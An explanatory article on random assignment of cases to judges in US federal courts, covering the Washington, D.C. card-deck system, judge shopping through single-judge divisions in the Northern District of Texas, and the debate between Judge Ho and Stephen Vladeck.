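# Random assignment of cases to judges and the ways it is evaded

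## How courts assign cases and why many do it by lot

In random assignment, a court chooses the judge for each case by lot from a pool. Each judge in the pool has an equal chance of being chosen, or an unequal one that the court has made public. Courts use the method so that nobody with a stake in the outcome, whether a litigant, a lawyer, a government or a colleague on the bench, can pick the judge. Lawyers call the list or software used for the draw the "wheel", and some courts call it a "deck".

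*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) reports that 162 countries assign cases to judges at random to deter corruption, a figure from the World Bank's *Doing Business 2020*. The count is best treated as approximate, because the World Bank discontinued the series in September 2021 after data irregularities were found in the 2018 and 2020 editions. It is also based on countries' rules, which clerks can evade by steering cases to particular judges. Some other court systems assign cases by a rule fixed in advance or let a chief justice choose. Random assignment is also used to match customs inspectors with shipments and reviewers with academic papers, and it might be useful for choosing who reviews the actions of an AI system.

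### Districts, divisions and the statute

The United States has 94 federal judicial districts, each with a trial court called the district court. Every state has at least one district, and the largest have four. The President nominates the judges, the Senate confirms them, and nearly all of them serve for life. An older judge with enough years of service may take "senior status" and carry a lighter caseload. The districts are grouped into larger regions called circuits, each with an appeals court and a judicial council that oversees administration.

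Many districts are split into geographic divisions with their own courthouses. In the Northern District of Alabama, for example, the main office in Birmingham serves Blount, Jefferson and Shelby counties, while a Northeastern Division serves Cullman, Jackson and other counties, according to vLex's *District court directory and filing requirements*. A court with divisions must decide whether to choose the judge for a new case from the division or from the whole district. The choice matters most where a division has only one judge, because a random draw within that division can only select that judge.

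No general federal statute requires federal district courts to assign cases by lot. The governing provision, section 137(a) of Title 28 of the US Code, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Division of business among district judges*, does not mention chance. It says that a court with more than one judge divides its business according to its own rules and orders. The chief judge is responsible for seeing that the court follows them, and assigns any cases they do not cover. If the judges of a district cannot agree on rules, the judicial council of the circuit makes the necessary orders. Congress enacted this version in 1948. Under the older law of 1911, which did not mention chance either, the judges divided the work by agreement, and the senior circuit judge stepped in if they failed to agree.

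Congress has required random assignment only for narrow classes of cases. In 2018 it required that disputes over the fees of performing rights societies, the bodies that license public performances of songs, go to a randomly chosen judge. PolicyRisk's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* explains that the draw excludes any judge who already has continuing control of the society's consent decree, the court-approved settlement under which it operates. An earlier law, of January 2011, set up a ten-year pilot programme for patent cases in at least six districts. Each patent case was randomly assigned to one of the court's judges. A judge who had not volunteered for patent work could decline the case, which was then randomly reassigned to one who had. Congress evidently saw a risk that litigants would pick the pilot districts to secure a given outcome, since it asked for reports on any evidence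 of this.

For everything else, random assignment depends on local rules and encouragement from above. Judge Gregory Van Tatenhove (2024) made the case for it in *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts*, a memorandum to district judges that he wrote while chairing a committee of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. He wrote that random assignment deters both judge shopping and the assignment of cases by courts according to the perceived merits of particular judges. A chief judge who gives the hard cases to the colleague he thinks most capable is choosing who decides them, even if he means well.

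### One draw, step by step

The federal district court in Washington, D.C., has published more than most courts about how it assigns cases by lot, because the practice became a political issue. In May 2025 the House Judiciary Committee (2025) wrote to the court's clerk to ask how four lawsuits connected with the Trump administration had all gone to Chief Judge James Boasberg. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025), the federal courts' central agency, described the procedure in its reply on June 18.

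The court sorts civil cases into 14 categories, among them antitrust, contract, habeas corpus, and requests for a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction, which are orders that halt something while a case is pending. Each category has its own deck of judges' names in the court's software. The liaison to the court's Calendar and Case Management Committee builds the decks before any case arrives, and only the liaison and a backup can do so. The committee decides how often each judge's name appears. Every active judge gets the same number of cards whenever a deck is refilled, but the chief judge and the senior judges may take fewer cards in decks of their choosing.

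When a plaintiff sues, their lawyer marks a category on a cover sheet, which determines the deck of virtual cards the software will use. The software draws one card, and the case goes to the judge named on it. The judge's identity is known from then on. Two of Boasberg's four cases reached him on the day they were filed, and the other two reached him the next day.

Each card drawn is removed from the deck, so the odds change with every draw. Suppose ten judges start with five cards each, for a total of 50. After ten draws, 40 cards remain. A judge who has already drawn three cases has two cards left and a 5% chance of getting the next one, while a judge who has drawn none has five cards left and a 12.5% chance. Over a full cycle each judge gets the same number of cases, but the chances of getting any particular case can differ. If the court let the deck run down to its last card, anyone who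 had kept count would know the next judge. The court avoids this by adding a complete new set when the deck falls to a threshold set by the committee. Suppose 20 cards remain, including four for the less busy judge and none for the busier one. Their chances of getting the next case are 20% and zero. Adding 50 new cards changes those chances to 9 in 70 and 5 in 70, or about 13% and 7%.

If the plaintiff asks for a restraining order or preliminary injunction within seven days of filing, the court moves the case into the category for such requests. The same judge keeps the case but gets back a card in the original deck and loses one in the deck for urgent motions. This happened in two of the four cases that the House committee had asked about, including the suit by the group American Oversight over officials' use of the messaging app Signal.

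As an exception to the random draw, a new case related to an older one goes to the judge who has the older one. The court has tried to keep this exception narrow. In *Tripp v. Executive Office of President* (2000), its calendar committee refused to treat a suit as related to earlier litigation over FBI files and sent the suit back for a random draw. The committee reasoned that a broad reading of the exception could overload one judge with cases only tangentially linked to the first.

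The court does not publish the make-up of the decks. Staff may describe the process in general terms, but an employee who reveals a deck's composition to anyone outside the committee, other than the chief judge, risks dismissal. The Administrative Office defends the secrecy as a guard against judge shopping, and the arithmetic above supports this: a lawyer who knew the remaining cards could file on a day when a favoured judge's share was high. But the secrecy also makes the draws hard for outsiders to check. The House committee had complained that it could not verify the randomness independently, and had asked how many cards each judge had drawn and how many each had left at the time of each assignment. It did not receive those numbers. The assurance that all four draws were random rests on the court's own statement, which the Administrative Office passed on.

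The available figures are evidence against the charge of rigging. President Trump called it "statistically IMPOSSIBLE" that Boasberg should have received a fourth case connected with him, The Denver Gazette reported. If only four such cases had existed, the chance of one named judge among 24 drawing them all would have been about 1 in 330,000. But the court received 145 early applications for restraining orders and injunctions between January 20 and June 11, 2025, of which 112 named the federal government as defendant. Boasberg received five of the 145, slightly fewer than an even share. That share would have been about six if the court had 24 judges, as The Daily Beast says, or about seven if it had 20, as SAN's *Trump goes after judge overseeing Signal chat lawsuit, calls system ‘rigged’* says. Trump also asked for a "wheel" type of rotation. A strict rotation would be worse than random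 assignment in one respect, because anyone who watched the sequence could work out whose turn came next.

*Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (Stern, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020) sets four requirements for such systems. A draw must produce the prescribed probabilities, no outsider should be able to predict or influence it, the public must know all the relevant details of the mechanism, and anyone checking afterwards must be able to trace every use of it. Openness alone does not make a draw fair. The Vietnam draft lotteries were held in public, with balls in a transparent urn, but later analysis found a bias towards dates late in the calendar, whose balls had gone in last. Analysts found no bias in the software that selects American jurors, but its code was never public and people distrusted it. The D.C. decks resemble the jury software. The paper also describes a fraud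 that secrecy makes easy, in which the person running a draw looks at the result, discards it and secretly draws again. Nothing in the record suggests that this happened in Washington, but an outsider has no way to rule it out.

### How much depends on the judge

How cases are assigned matters because competent judges can reach different results, and asylum cases provide some of the starkest evidence of this. In the United States, an asylum officer or an immigration judge decides whether an applicant may stay. Both are employees of the executive branch, not life-tenured federal judges. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) covers some 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, along with appeals. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another.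 Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that differed from the court's average by more than 50%.

The 5% and 88% are the ends of the range, and the decisions date from the early 2000s, so they don't show what a Colombian applicant would face in Miami now. But many other adjudicators also differed widely. In one regional asylum office, 60% of the officers departed by more than half from the office's average for Chinese applicants. Some granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it in as many as 68% of their cases. When a clerk randomly assigns large numbers of applications from one nationality, each judge should get about the same mix of strong and weak claims, so the differences in grant rates probably come mostly from the judges themselves. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also found that the chance of success varied strongly with the judge's sex and earlier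 career and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer.

Judges and scholars have argued heatedly over whether the same holds in ordinary federal courts. Harry Edwards, a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, maintained that law, not personal politics, controls how judges decide. The law professor Richard Revesz examined that court's rulings on the Environmental Protection Agency and found that Republican appointees voted more often than Democratic ones to overturn the agency's rules when industry challenged them on procedural grounds. When environmental groups brought the challenge, the pattern reversed. Edwards called Revesz's interpretations bogus, and the two exchanged further articles. Whoever is right, litigants have reason to care which judge they get. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues observe that many lawyers think they can predict the outcome of a case once they know the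 judge, but not on the day before filing.

Assigning cases by lot does not reduce these differences between judges. In a court consisting only of the two Miami judges, with equal caseloads, every Colombian applicant would have a 46.5% chance of winning before the draw, the average of 5% and 88%. After the draw, each applicant's chance would be either 5% or 88%, as it would be without a lot. But the lot prevents applicants from choosing the lenient judge and government lawyers from sending them to the harsh one.

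### The objection from arbitrariness

Many people consider this a poor sort of justice. Robert Jackson, a US Attorney General, told Congress in 1940 that it was "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend largely on which judge hears the case. On this view, a court that draws lots has given up on treating like cases alike and merely spreads the unfairness evenly. Having had the same chance as everyone else of getting the other judge seems little comfort to an applicant who gets the 5% judge.

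Stern and colleagues defend the lot by considering the alternative. They write that judges bring prior views to court, and should, and that each has a history of decisions and opinions that a well-advised party can study. If parties could influence the selection, those with more money, information or connections would tend to steer their cases to sympathetic judges. Stern and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial in which patients choose their own treatment. Richer and better educated patients would choose better, but they would also have recovered better anyway, so nobody could tell what the treatment had done. Drawing lots stops wealth from influencing which treatment a patient gets or which judge hears a party's case.

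The reply is sound, but it answers only half of the objection. It shows that assigning cases by lot is fairer than letting the parties choose, but not that a spread in grant rates from 5% to 88% is tolerable. No method of assignment could make it tolerable, so the spread has to be reduced by other means. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend better training and a more effective and independent appeal, and they decline to recommend quotas for grants. Random assignment helps such reforms because it let the researchers attribute the disparities to the judges. If lawyers had chosen the judges, a judge with a high grant rate might merely have attracted the strongest claims.

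A wise administrator who matched each case to the judge best suited to it might well produce better decisions on average than assignment by lot. But this would also give one person the power that the lot is meant to disperse, so whether to prefer it depends on how far one trusts the administrator.

### The arithmetic of capture

Capture means that a party with an interest in the outcome controls a decision-maker's judgment through reward, pressure, loyalty or selection. To see how much assignment by lot protects against it, suppose that a party has a single case, that each of ten judges is equally likely to be assigned it, and that influencing a judge costs an amount *c*.

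If the party has to act before the draw, influencing one judge gives it a 1 in 10 chance that the case will go to that judge. Influencing *k* judges gives a chance of *k* in 10 and costs *k* times *c*, so the party needs five judges for an even chance and all ten for certainty. The risk of exposure also grows. If each judge approached has a one in five chance of reporting the approach, independently of the others, the party has an 80% chance of going unreported after approaching one judge, 33% after five and 11% after ten.

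Once the court has announced the judge, those multiples no longer apply. The party knows whom to approach, and winning over that one person wins the case. The cost is *c* again, so a party that can wait has no reason to pay the higher price. Because the lot protects only the selection of the judge, courts rely on other things to protect the judge afterward, such as life tenure, the criminal law of bribery, and appeal.

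How much this matters depends on the time between the draw and the decision. In the suit over deportations under the Alien Enemies Act, the plaintiffs filed on Saturday, March 15, 2025, and Boasberg issued a restraining order the same day, so there was almost no time for anyone to influence him beforehand. But the pressure continued as the case went on. Law&Crime, a legal news site, reports that government lawyers asked the appeals court to take him off the case and that Trump called for his impeachment, which drew a rare public rebuke from Chief Justice John Roberts. In March 2026 the same decks assigned Boasberg a damages suit by one of the deported men, who says he was tortured in a prison in El Salvador. Under the court's rules, the judge chosen by lot normally handles everything that follows in a case, possibly for years, and everyone knows who he is throughout.

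Unlike bribes and threats, loyalty and selection can affect the whole pool of judges before any case exists. A government that has appointed six of the ten judges, and can count on their loyalty, has a 6 in 10 chance of getting a loyal judge in every draw without approaching anybody, even if the lot is perfectly honest. The draw operator, the person or office that runs the lot, can also alter its inputs, settings or results. In Washington only two people can build the decks. Corrupting one of them might cost far less than corrupting ten judges, which is presumably why the court restricts their access so tightly and makes tampering a ground for dismissal.

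### Forum shopping and judge shopping

Before any draw takes place, litigants can lawfully improve their odds by suing in a court that is likely to be favourable, which is called forum shopping. Judge shopping means acting so that a particular judge, or one of very few, will decide the case. American law tolerates a good deal of forum shopping, but judges treat attempts to manipulate the assignment of a case as abuse and may punish them.

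Congress gives plaintiffs some choice of court. The rules of venue, which determine where a plaintiff may sue, often allow more than one district, such as the one where the defendant lives and the one where the events took place. A lawyer who picks the better of two permitted courts is using the rules as written, and the defendant can ask for a transfer. The plaintiff also still doesn't know which judge in that court will be drawn. Judge shopping removes that uncertainty and defeats the purpose of random assignment, which is to keep the parties from choosing their judge. It also harms the judge's standing, since the losing side has reason to think that its opponent chose who would decide the case.

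Forum shopping and judge shopping nevertheless differ only in degree. If two of the ten judges in one district favour a plaintiff's position and eight of the ten do in another, moving the suit raises the chance of drawing a favourable judge from 20% to 80%, even if both courts assign cases by lot. The House Judiciary Committee cited a press report that plaintiffs were suing the Trump administration in districts with few or no Trump-appointed judges. That is forum shopping, which is lawful where the venue rules permit it, but the plaintiffs are plainly seeking a certain kind of judge. In a single-judge division there is no difference between the two practices, because a plaintiff who chooses the courthouse also chooses the judge.

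## Single-judge divisions in the Northern District of Texas

Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk receives every new case filed in Amarillo, Texas, so a plaintiff who files a civil suit there knows which judge will get it. Amarillo belongs to the Northern District of Texas, which covers 100 counties from Dallas to the Panhandle. Congress split the district into seven divisions, and in each of five divisions a single judge now receives all new civil cases. Those five cover 85 of the counties, though most of the district's people live around Dallas and Fort Worth. Texas and conservative groups have used the single-judge divisions to challenge Democratic administrations, and since 2025 the Trump administration's Justice Department has used them too.

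### The draw in Dallas and the fixed judge in Amarillo

The Dallas division assigns new civil cases at random among ten judges. Under the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026), which took effect on April 13, five active judges each have a 12% chance of receiving a new civil case. Chief Judge Reed O'Connor, whose chambers are in Fort Worth, has a 5% chance, and four senior judges have between 6% and 11%. The clerk keeps a deck of cards, as the court in Washington, D.C., does, but the Northern District publishes each judge's share. A judge who draws a criminal case with many defendants loses an extra card for every five defendants, presumably to offset the extra work.

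A plaintiff in Dallas can change the odds of drawing a particular judge by requesting a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction. The clerk may not assign senior judges any case with such a request, nor any patent case or proposed class action. Suits against federal policies often request a preliminary injunction, which leaves only the six active judges, who together have 65% of the civil cards. If the clerk keeps their relative shares, O'Connor's chance of getting the case rises from 5% to about 8%, and each of the other five judges' chances rises from 12% to about 18%. A lawyer can calculate these odds before filing but cannot know which judge will get the case.

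The Northern District of Texas' *Appendices* (2026), which the court updated on September 1, list Kacsmaryk as the only district judge for Amarillo and O'Connor as the only one for Wichita Falls. According to the same document, each civil case goes to a judge by random draw, but these two divisions have only one judge each to draw. Even the docket numbers are largely predictable. When Ronny Jackson, a Republican congressman, sued in Amarillo in 2025, his case became 2:25-CV-236-Z, as the heading of Kacsmaryk's *Judgment* (2025) shows. Jackson's lawyers could have known everything except the 236 before filing, because the 2 is the court's number for Amarillo, the 25 is the year and the Z is Kacsmaryk's letter.

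Until the end of 2024, new civil cases in the Lubbock, Abilene and San Angelo divisions were assigned by a draw between two judges. Judge Wes Hendrix received 67% and Senior Judge Sam Cummings 33%, according to the Northern District of Texas' *Second Amended Special Order No. 3-345*. Bloomberg Law's *Sole Judge to Hear All Cases in Three North Texas Divisions* (2025) reports that an order of December 31, 2024, gave Hendrix all civil and criminal cases in the three divisions. The order created three more single-judge divisions, though taking a senior judge off new cases is an ordinary step. Nine months earlier, the Judicial Conference had recommended drawing judges district-wide for suits against state and federal policies. The district declined to follow that advice, as Thomsen (2024) reported in *US Judge Shopping Curb Thwarted as Texas Court Resists*.

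Fort Worth falls between the extremes. The Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 3-347* (2022) set each judge's share of cases there from January 2023, and the same three judges are on the court's September 2026 list.

| Division | Who receives new civil cases | Where the judge has chambers |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Ten judges by draw, with shares of 5% to 12% | Dallas, except O'Connor (Fort Worth) |
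| Fort Worth | O'Connor 45%, Mark Pittman 45%, Terry Means 10% (order of December 2022) | Fort Worth |
| Amarillo | Kacsmaryk | Amarillo |
| Wichita Falls | O'Connor | Fort Worth |
| Lubbock | Hendrix | Lubbock |
| Abilene | Hendrix | Lubbock |
| San Angelo | Hendrix | Lubbock |

On these figures, a plaintiff who wants O'Connor has a 5% chance of getting him in Dallas, 45% in Fort Worth and 100% in Wichita Falls. Federal venue law determines which districts a plaintiff may sue in, but not which division within a district, so a plaintiff with a statewide dispute can often file in any of the seven courthouses.

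If a judge steps aside from a case, the clerk draws again from the same division. If no judge is left there, the case goes to the chief judge for instructions, under the Northern District of Texas' *Amended Special Order 3-249* (2019). O'Connor is now chief judge, so by the order's wording, a case he stepped aside from in Wichita Falls would come back to him for reassignment.

### Suits against the Biden administration

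Texas began filing strategically in the last years of the Obama administration, according to The Texas Tribune's *Under Trump, Texas' foot soldiers became federal judges* (2023). Its one dependable option at the time was O'Connor, a George W. Bush appointee who heard most of the cases in Wichita Falls and Fort Worth. Trump then appointed judges in seven single-judge divisions across the state, including Kacsmaryk, who came directly from First Liberty, a religious liberty law firm. The Tribune reports that after Joe Biden took office in January 2021, Texas relied especially on Kacsmaryk, O'Connor and Drew Tipton, a judge in Victoria in the Southern District.

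In 2022, The New Republic reported that Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, had sued the Biden administration 20 times, 13 of them in single-judge divisions with judges appointed by Trump. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, put the total at 29 or more, including seven in Amarillo, in a letter to the district's chief judge that Senate Democrats (2023) released that April. The total had reached at least 47 by late September 2024. In *Stephen Vladeck Replies to Judge Reed O'Connor on Forum Selection and Judge-Shopping*, the law professor Stephen Vladeck counted 24 of those in single-judge divisions and another six where Texas had a 95% chance of drawing a particular judge.

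These totals cover all four federal districts in Texas, and the counts may use different definitions of a single-judge division. But the share hardly changed, from 13 of 20 suits (65%) in 2022 to 30 of 47 (64%) in 2024 if the near-certain draws are included. None of the 47 was filed in Austin, where the attorney general has his office. Vladeck adds that Texas has openly conceded that it chooses these divisions for their judges, not for any connection to the dispute.

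Many of the suits concerned national policies. In September 2021 Paxton sued in Amarillo over federal guidance on gender identity and workplace discrimination. Kacsmaryk blocked Biden's attempt to end the "Remain in Mexico" programme, which made asylum seekers wait across the border. In Fort Worth, O'Connor ruled for Navy SEALs who had religious objections to the military's vaccine mandate, and Texas sued there over the mask mandate for air travel, as CNN reported. Other states also sued in the district. Oklahoma sued the Federal Bureau of Prisons in Wichita Falls on the grounds that the town was about halfway between the state's officials and the bureau's. Vladeck calls this a stretch, and the same reasoning would justify filing in many places that have no connection to either side.

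The best-known private suit concerned mifepristone, a drug widely used for abortions. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, filed it in Amarillo for doctors who opposed abortion, and asked Kacsmaryk to overturn the Food and Drug Administration's approval of the drug. In April 2023 he suspended the approval nationwide. The Supreme Court paused his order two weeks later, before it had taken effect. In June 2024, 14 months after the order, the Court held unanimously that the doctors lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury of their own that entitled them to sue.

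### Suits by and with the Trump administration

During Trump's second term, the federal government began using the same courthouses. Mattathias Schwartz, a New York Times reporter who examined O'Connor's court, points out in KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* that the administration complains about "rogue" judges with power over national policy when it loses, but seeks out individual judges in North Texas who have the same power.

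In 2025 the administration sued Texas in Wichita Falls to stop the state from charging undocumented students the lower tuition rate for residents. Paxton, who was the state's lawyer but wanted it to lose, immediately filed a notice declining to defend the policy, and O'Connor ordered an end to it that afternoon.

In June 2026 the two governments swapped places. Texas sued the Justice Department, again in Wichita Falls, over a Biden-era rule that let immigration judges shelve deportation cases indefinitely, a practice known as administrative closure. A lawyer from the America First Legal Foundation, which the Trump adviser Stephen Miller had founded, assisted Paxton. Talking Points Memo reconstructed the day from the timestamps:

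- At 1:51 p.m. Texas filed its complaint.
- At 2:59 p.m., 68 minutes later, Texas and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to grant what the complaint sought.
- At 6:29 p.m., 278 minutes after the filing, O'Connor annulled the rule and permanently barred the department from issuing another like it without an "express statutory basis".

The immediate effect may be small because the administration had already restricted closures and, according to an official who spoke to Talking Points Memo, immigration judges could still close cases under a different authority. The official also said that the department had settled because it thought Paxton was right. A government may honestly agree with a challenge to a predecessor's rule, and Monica Haymond, a law professor at Northwestern, noted that friendly settlements go back to the Carter administration. She found the speed and breadth of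 the order unusual. O'Connor made it without hearing any argument against it.

The order also binds later administrations. Normally an agency that wants to repeal a rule must publish a proposal and consider public comments, and a later administration can restore the rule through the same process. Nick Bednar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the administration avoided that process and bound its successors by conceding in court that it never had the power to make the rule. The immigrants whose cases judges might have shelved were not parties. Haymond observed that such a decision can stand even if it is wrong, since neither party wanted to appeal.

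She also doubted whether there was a case at all. Federal courts may decide only real disputes, and it was unclear to her how the rule harmed Texas. A judge has to consider whether a plaintiff has standing even if neither side raises the question. Kacsmaryk has considered standing and ruled against a Republican plaintiff. On October 31, 2025, he dismissed for lack of standing the suit that Jackson and others had brought against Shirley Weber, California's secretary of state. O'Connor had three and a half hours between the joint motion and his order to decide whether Texas had standing and whether the rule was lawful.

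Random assignment matters more in a suit like this, where both sides want the same order, than in an ordinary one. A defendant who wants to win can resist the plaintiff's choice of judge by asking for a transfer, and can contest the facts and appeal. When the parties agree, only the judge might object. Under a district-wide draw, Texas and the department could still have filed together, but they would have risked getting a judge who asked for a hearing or invited an outside lawyer to defend the rule.

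The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, once said that a law letting the Environmental Protection Agency choose the judge in its own Clean Air Act cases would raise "profound issues under the due process clause", as quoted in Mead's *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law*. The Justice Department has nearly the same power in Wichita Falls whenever the venue rules allow it to sue there. The analogy is imperfect, because any plaintiff can make the same choice, and the only judge available is the one who already sits there. But a defendant sued by the government may not be reassured by the fact that other plaintiffs could have picked the same judge.

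The Federal Trade Commission drew a similar complaint in autumn 2026, when it sued a transgender health organisation. On October 20, Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate* described the suit as a departure for an agency whose healthcare work had centred on deceptive marketing, monopolies and price-fixing. It also reported concern about the agency's choice of a "conservative-friendly Texas district". Whether this was judge shopping or only forum shopping depends on which division the agency filed in.

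### The judges' defence

James Ho's *Forum Shopping, Forum Shaming, and the Fear of Being Booed* gives the fullest defence of the single-judge divisions. Ho sits on the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and he first made the argument in an April 2024 speech to lawyers in Midland, which has one federal district judge. Ho argues that Congress put federal courts in smaller cities so that people there could reach them, and that a small city may need only one judge. If courts drew judges from the whole district, people in Dallas and Houston would usually still appear before a local judge, but a resident of Amarillo would more likely than not have to litigate before a judge in Dallas, some 400 miles away by Ho's figure. He says Americans outside the big cities should not carry heavier burdens to protect the same constitutional rights.

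Ho then gives examples of forum shopping by other litigants. The Biden Justice Department sued Apple in New Jersey, where, according to a press report he cites, it expected a friendly appeals court. It challenged the floating barriers Texas had placed in the Rio Grande from Austin, more than 200 miles away, although the court in Del Rio was closer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Austin Judges Shop For Cases With "Mutual Consent"* makes the same complaint and notes that Del Rio had only one judge at the time. California's attorney general files certain suits in San Francisco rather than Sacramento, and Maryland's files in Greenbelt rather than Baltimore, because, Ho says, presidents of one party appointed every judge they could draw there.

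His closest parallel is William Wayne Justice, a liberal judge in the Eastern District of Texas who issued landmark rulings on prisons, juvenile detention and the schooling of immigrant children. For years he heard every federal case filed in Tyler, and civil rights lawyers filed their suits there. When Tyler got a second judge, the lawyers began filing in Sherman, and later in Paris, where he briefly had all the cases. David Richards, one of those lawyers, described this strategy openly in a memoir of the judge. Ho asks why critics who honour Justice object to the same practice in Amarillo.

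The misconduct that worries Ho is "forum selling", in which a judge bends procedures or rulings to attract the cases he wants. He sees it in patent and bankruptcy courts, where lawyers bring lucrative work, and notes that the 2024 policy did not address those courts. Appeals courts had repeatedly ordered judges in patent divisions to transfer cases they had wrongly kept. By his count, they had never ordered a transfer from Amarillo, and the government hadn't even asked for one in the mifepristone case. Ho argues that if the objection is to one judge blocking a policy for the whole country, Congress or the Supreme Court should end such injunctions for judges everywhere. Until then, he says, appeals courts can correct mistakes on constitutional questions without deferring to the trial judge. He concludes that the critics dislike certain outcomes and are trying to shame judges into changing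 them.

O'Connor took a similar position in September 2024, when he opened a Fort Worth conference of the Federalist Society, the conservative lawyers' association. In *Judge Reed O'Connor's Remarks On Forum Selection and "Judge Shopping"* (2024), he joked that the city was welcoming, but not for judge shopping. Bloomberg Law's *Political pressure drives forum shopping policy key judge says* reports that he attributed the Judicial Conference's policy to "external political criticism" and was grateful to those who had resisted it on behalf of people in his district. He also accused critics of undermining public support for the courts and of teaching students to presume bad intentions in judges they disagree with.

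### Vladeck's reply

Vladeck answered within days and accepted some of O'Connor's argument. He does not claim that the judges are biased, but he thinks judge shopping does harm even when every judge behaves perfectly, because the public sees plaintiffs picking the person who will rule for them. He cites Waco, where patent owners brought almost a quarter of the country's new patent suits to one judge, and senators from both parties objected without accusing the lawyers of anything unethical. Hardly anyone called that criticism an attack on the judiciary. He thinks the same objection should apply equally to suits about immigration.

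His argument about travel is the stronger one. Under the proposed reforms, a resident of Wichita Falls could still file there. A judge from elsewhere in the district might hear the case, but at most that judge would have to travel, as judges already do in much of the country. The Northern District of New York, which is also large and mostly rural, assigns all its judges to all its divisions, as Schumer's letter pointed out.

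The Northern District of Texas does not closely follow Ho's ideal of the local judge. O'Connor, the only judge for Wichita Falls, has his chambers in Fort Worth, and Hendrix serves Abilene and San Angelo from Lubbock. Of the five single-judge divisions, only Amarillo and Lubbock have a judge based in the city. In the other three, an in-person hearing requires the judge or the parties to travel. Ho's concern has force for a trial with local jurors and witnesses, such as a farmer's suit against an insurer, but much less for a challenge to a national rule, which judges can usually decide from written arguments filed online. A district could keep ordinary cases local and draw judges at random from the whole district only for suits over state or federal policy.

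Ho is right that both parties seek out friendly courts, and Justice's career shows that liberals have picked a single judge too. But this is a reason to change the system for everyone. The San Francisco example is weaker because even if a plaintiff there knows the party of the president who appointed the judge, they don't know which judge they will get, while a plaintiff in Amarillo knows both. The Justice Department avoided a single-judge court by choosing Austin over Del Rio, although Ho objects that Austin also has few available judges because its senior judges take cases only with their own consent.

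Ho's reliance on appeals applies poorly to the suit over immigration closures, because appeals courts act only when somebody appeals, and the only parties in that suit had already got most of what they wanted. He was speaking two years earlier, about cases that the federal government contested.

Kacsmaryk's dismissal of Jackson's suit shows that he doesn't automatically side with Republican plaintiffs. But one dismissal is weak evidence about bias in either direction, because a judge might be sympathetic to a cause and still find a particular claim hopeless. Vladeck's argument depends only on the public having grounds to suspect bias, and Texas's own explanation of why it files where it does supplies some. Jeff Brown, the judge in the single-judge Galveston division of the Southern District, has already acted on such concerns by adopting a rule that requires plaintiffs to explain what connects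 their suit to Galveston. He may transfer a suit that has no connection.

### What a district-wide draw would change

When Vladeck replied to O'Connor, Republican presidents had appointed 15 of the 16 judges taking new civil cases in the Northern District. A district-wide draw that gave each judge an equal chance would have reduced an Amarillo plaintiff's chance of getting a Republican appointee from 100% to about 94%, and the chance of getting Kacsmaryk from 100% to about 6%. How large a change this is depends on how much judges appointed by the same party differ from one another.

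Suppose a plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning before its chosen judge and a 30% chance before the district's one Democratic appointee. If it would have an 85% chance before each of the other 14 Republican appointees, random assignment across the district lowers its overall chance from 90% to about 82%. If it would have a 60% chance before each of them, its overall chance falls to 60%. Random assignment among judges appointed mostly by one party makes little difference when those judges think alike, but it still protects defendants from a judge whose views are far from his colleagues'.

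The plaintiffs' conduct suggests that they see differences among Republican appointees. In Dallas, Republican appointees receive about 88% of new civil cases, and Sam Lindsay, a Clinton appointee, receives the other 12%. A plaintiff that wanted only a Republican appointee would find those odds good. Yet Schumer wrote in 2023 that Texas had always sued where it could be sure of a preferred judge or one of a handful. Texas may also have valued speed or certainty, which would benefit a plaintiff even if all the judges agreed about the law.

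A district-wide draw could even make the Dallas odds more one-sided for suits requesting a preliminary injunction. With senior judges excluded, Lindsay's chance of receiving such a suit in Dallas is about 18%. It would fall to 11% if all nine active judges in the district had equal shares.

Capping the share of cases that goes to any one judge does little to stop a plaintiff who would accept more than one of them. The law professors Jonas Anderson and Paul Gugliuzza proposed that no case should have more than a 50% chance of going to a particular judge, according to The New Republic. Fort Worth meets that limit, since O'Connor and Pittman, a Trump appointee, each receive 45% of cases. But a plaintiff who is content with either has a 90% chance of drawing one of them. Vladeck's stricter proposal, that no judge should receive more than a third of a division's cases, would force the court to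 add judges or enlarge Means's share.

A change in the Northern District alone might also send plaintiffs elsewhere in the state, as Judge Justice's admirers once moved from Tyler to Sherman and Paris. Texas was already filing cases in Judge Tipton's court in Victoria during the Biden years. No method of assigning judges can change who is in the pool, which depends on vacancies and on which president fills them. The New Republic favoured more judgeships in Texas, but none of the ten that the Judicial Conference had recommended for the state in 2020 was for the Northern District.

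## Patent cases in Waco and large bankruptcies in Houston

Critics accuse two Texas courts of bending procedure to attract cases, a practice Ho called forum selling. In Waco, Judge Alan Albright encouraged patent owners to sue in his courtroom, and in 2021 he received nearly a quarter of the country's new patent suits. In Houston, the bankruptcy judge David R. Jones helped create a two-judge panel meant to win large corporate bankruptcies from New York and Delaware. He resigned in 2023 after a lawsuit revealed his relationship with a lawyer whose firm had appeared in his court.

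### Albright's courtroom

The Eastern District of Texas was a centre of patent litigation before Waco. Gugliuzza and Anderson's *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?* describes a 15-year campaign by the district's judges to attract the country's biggest patent cases. In 2015 patent owners filed more than 2,500 suits there, nearly half the national total. Judge Rodney Gilstrap heard most of them in Marshall, a town of 23,000. In 2017 the Supreme Court's decision in *TC Heartland*, on where patent owners may sue, made it harder to file in the Eastern District.

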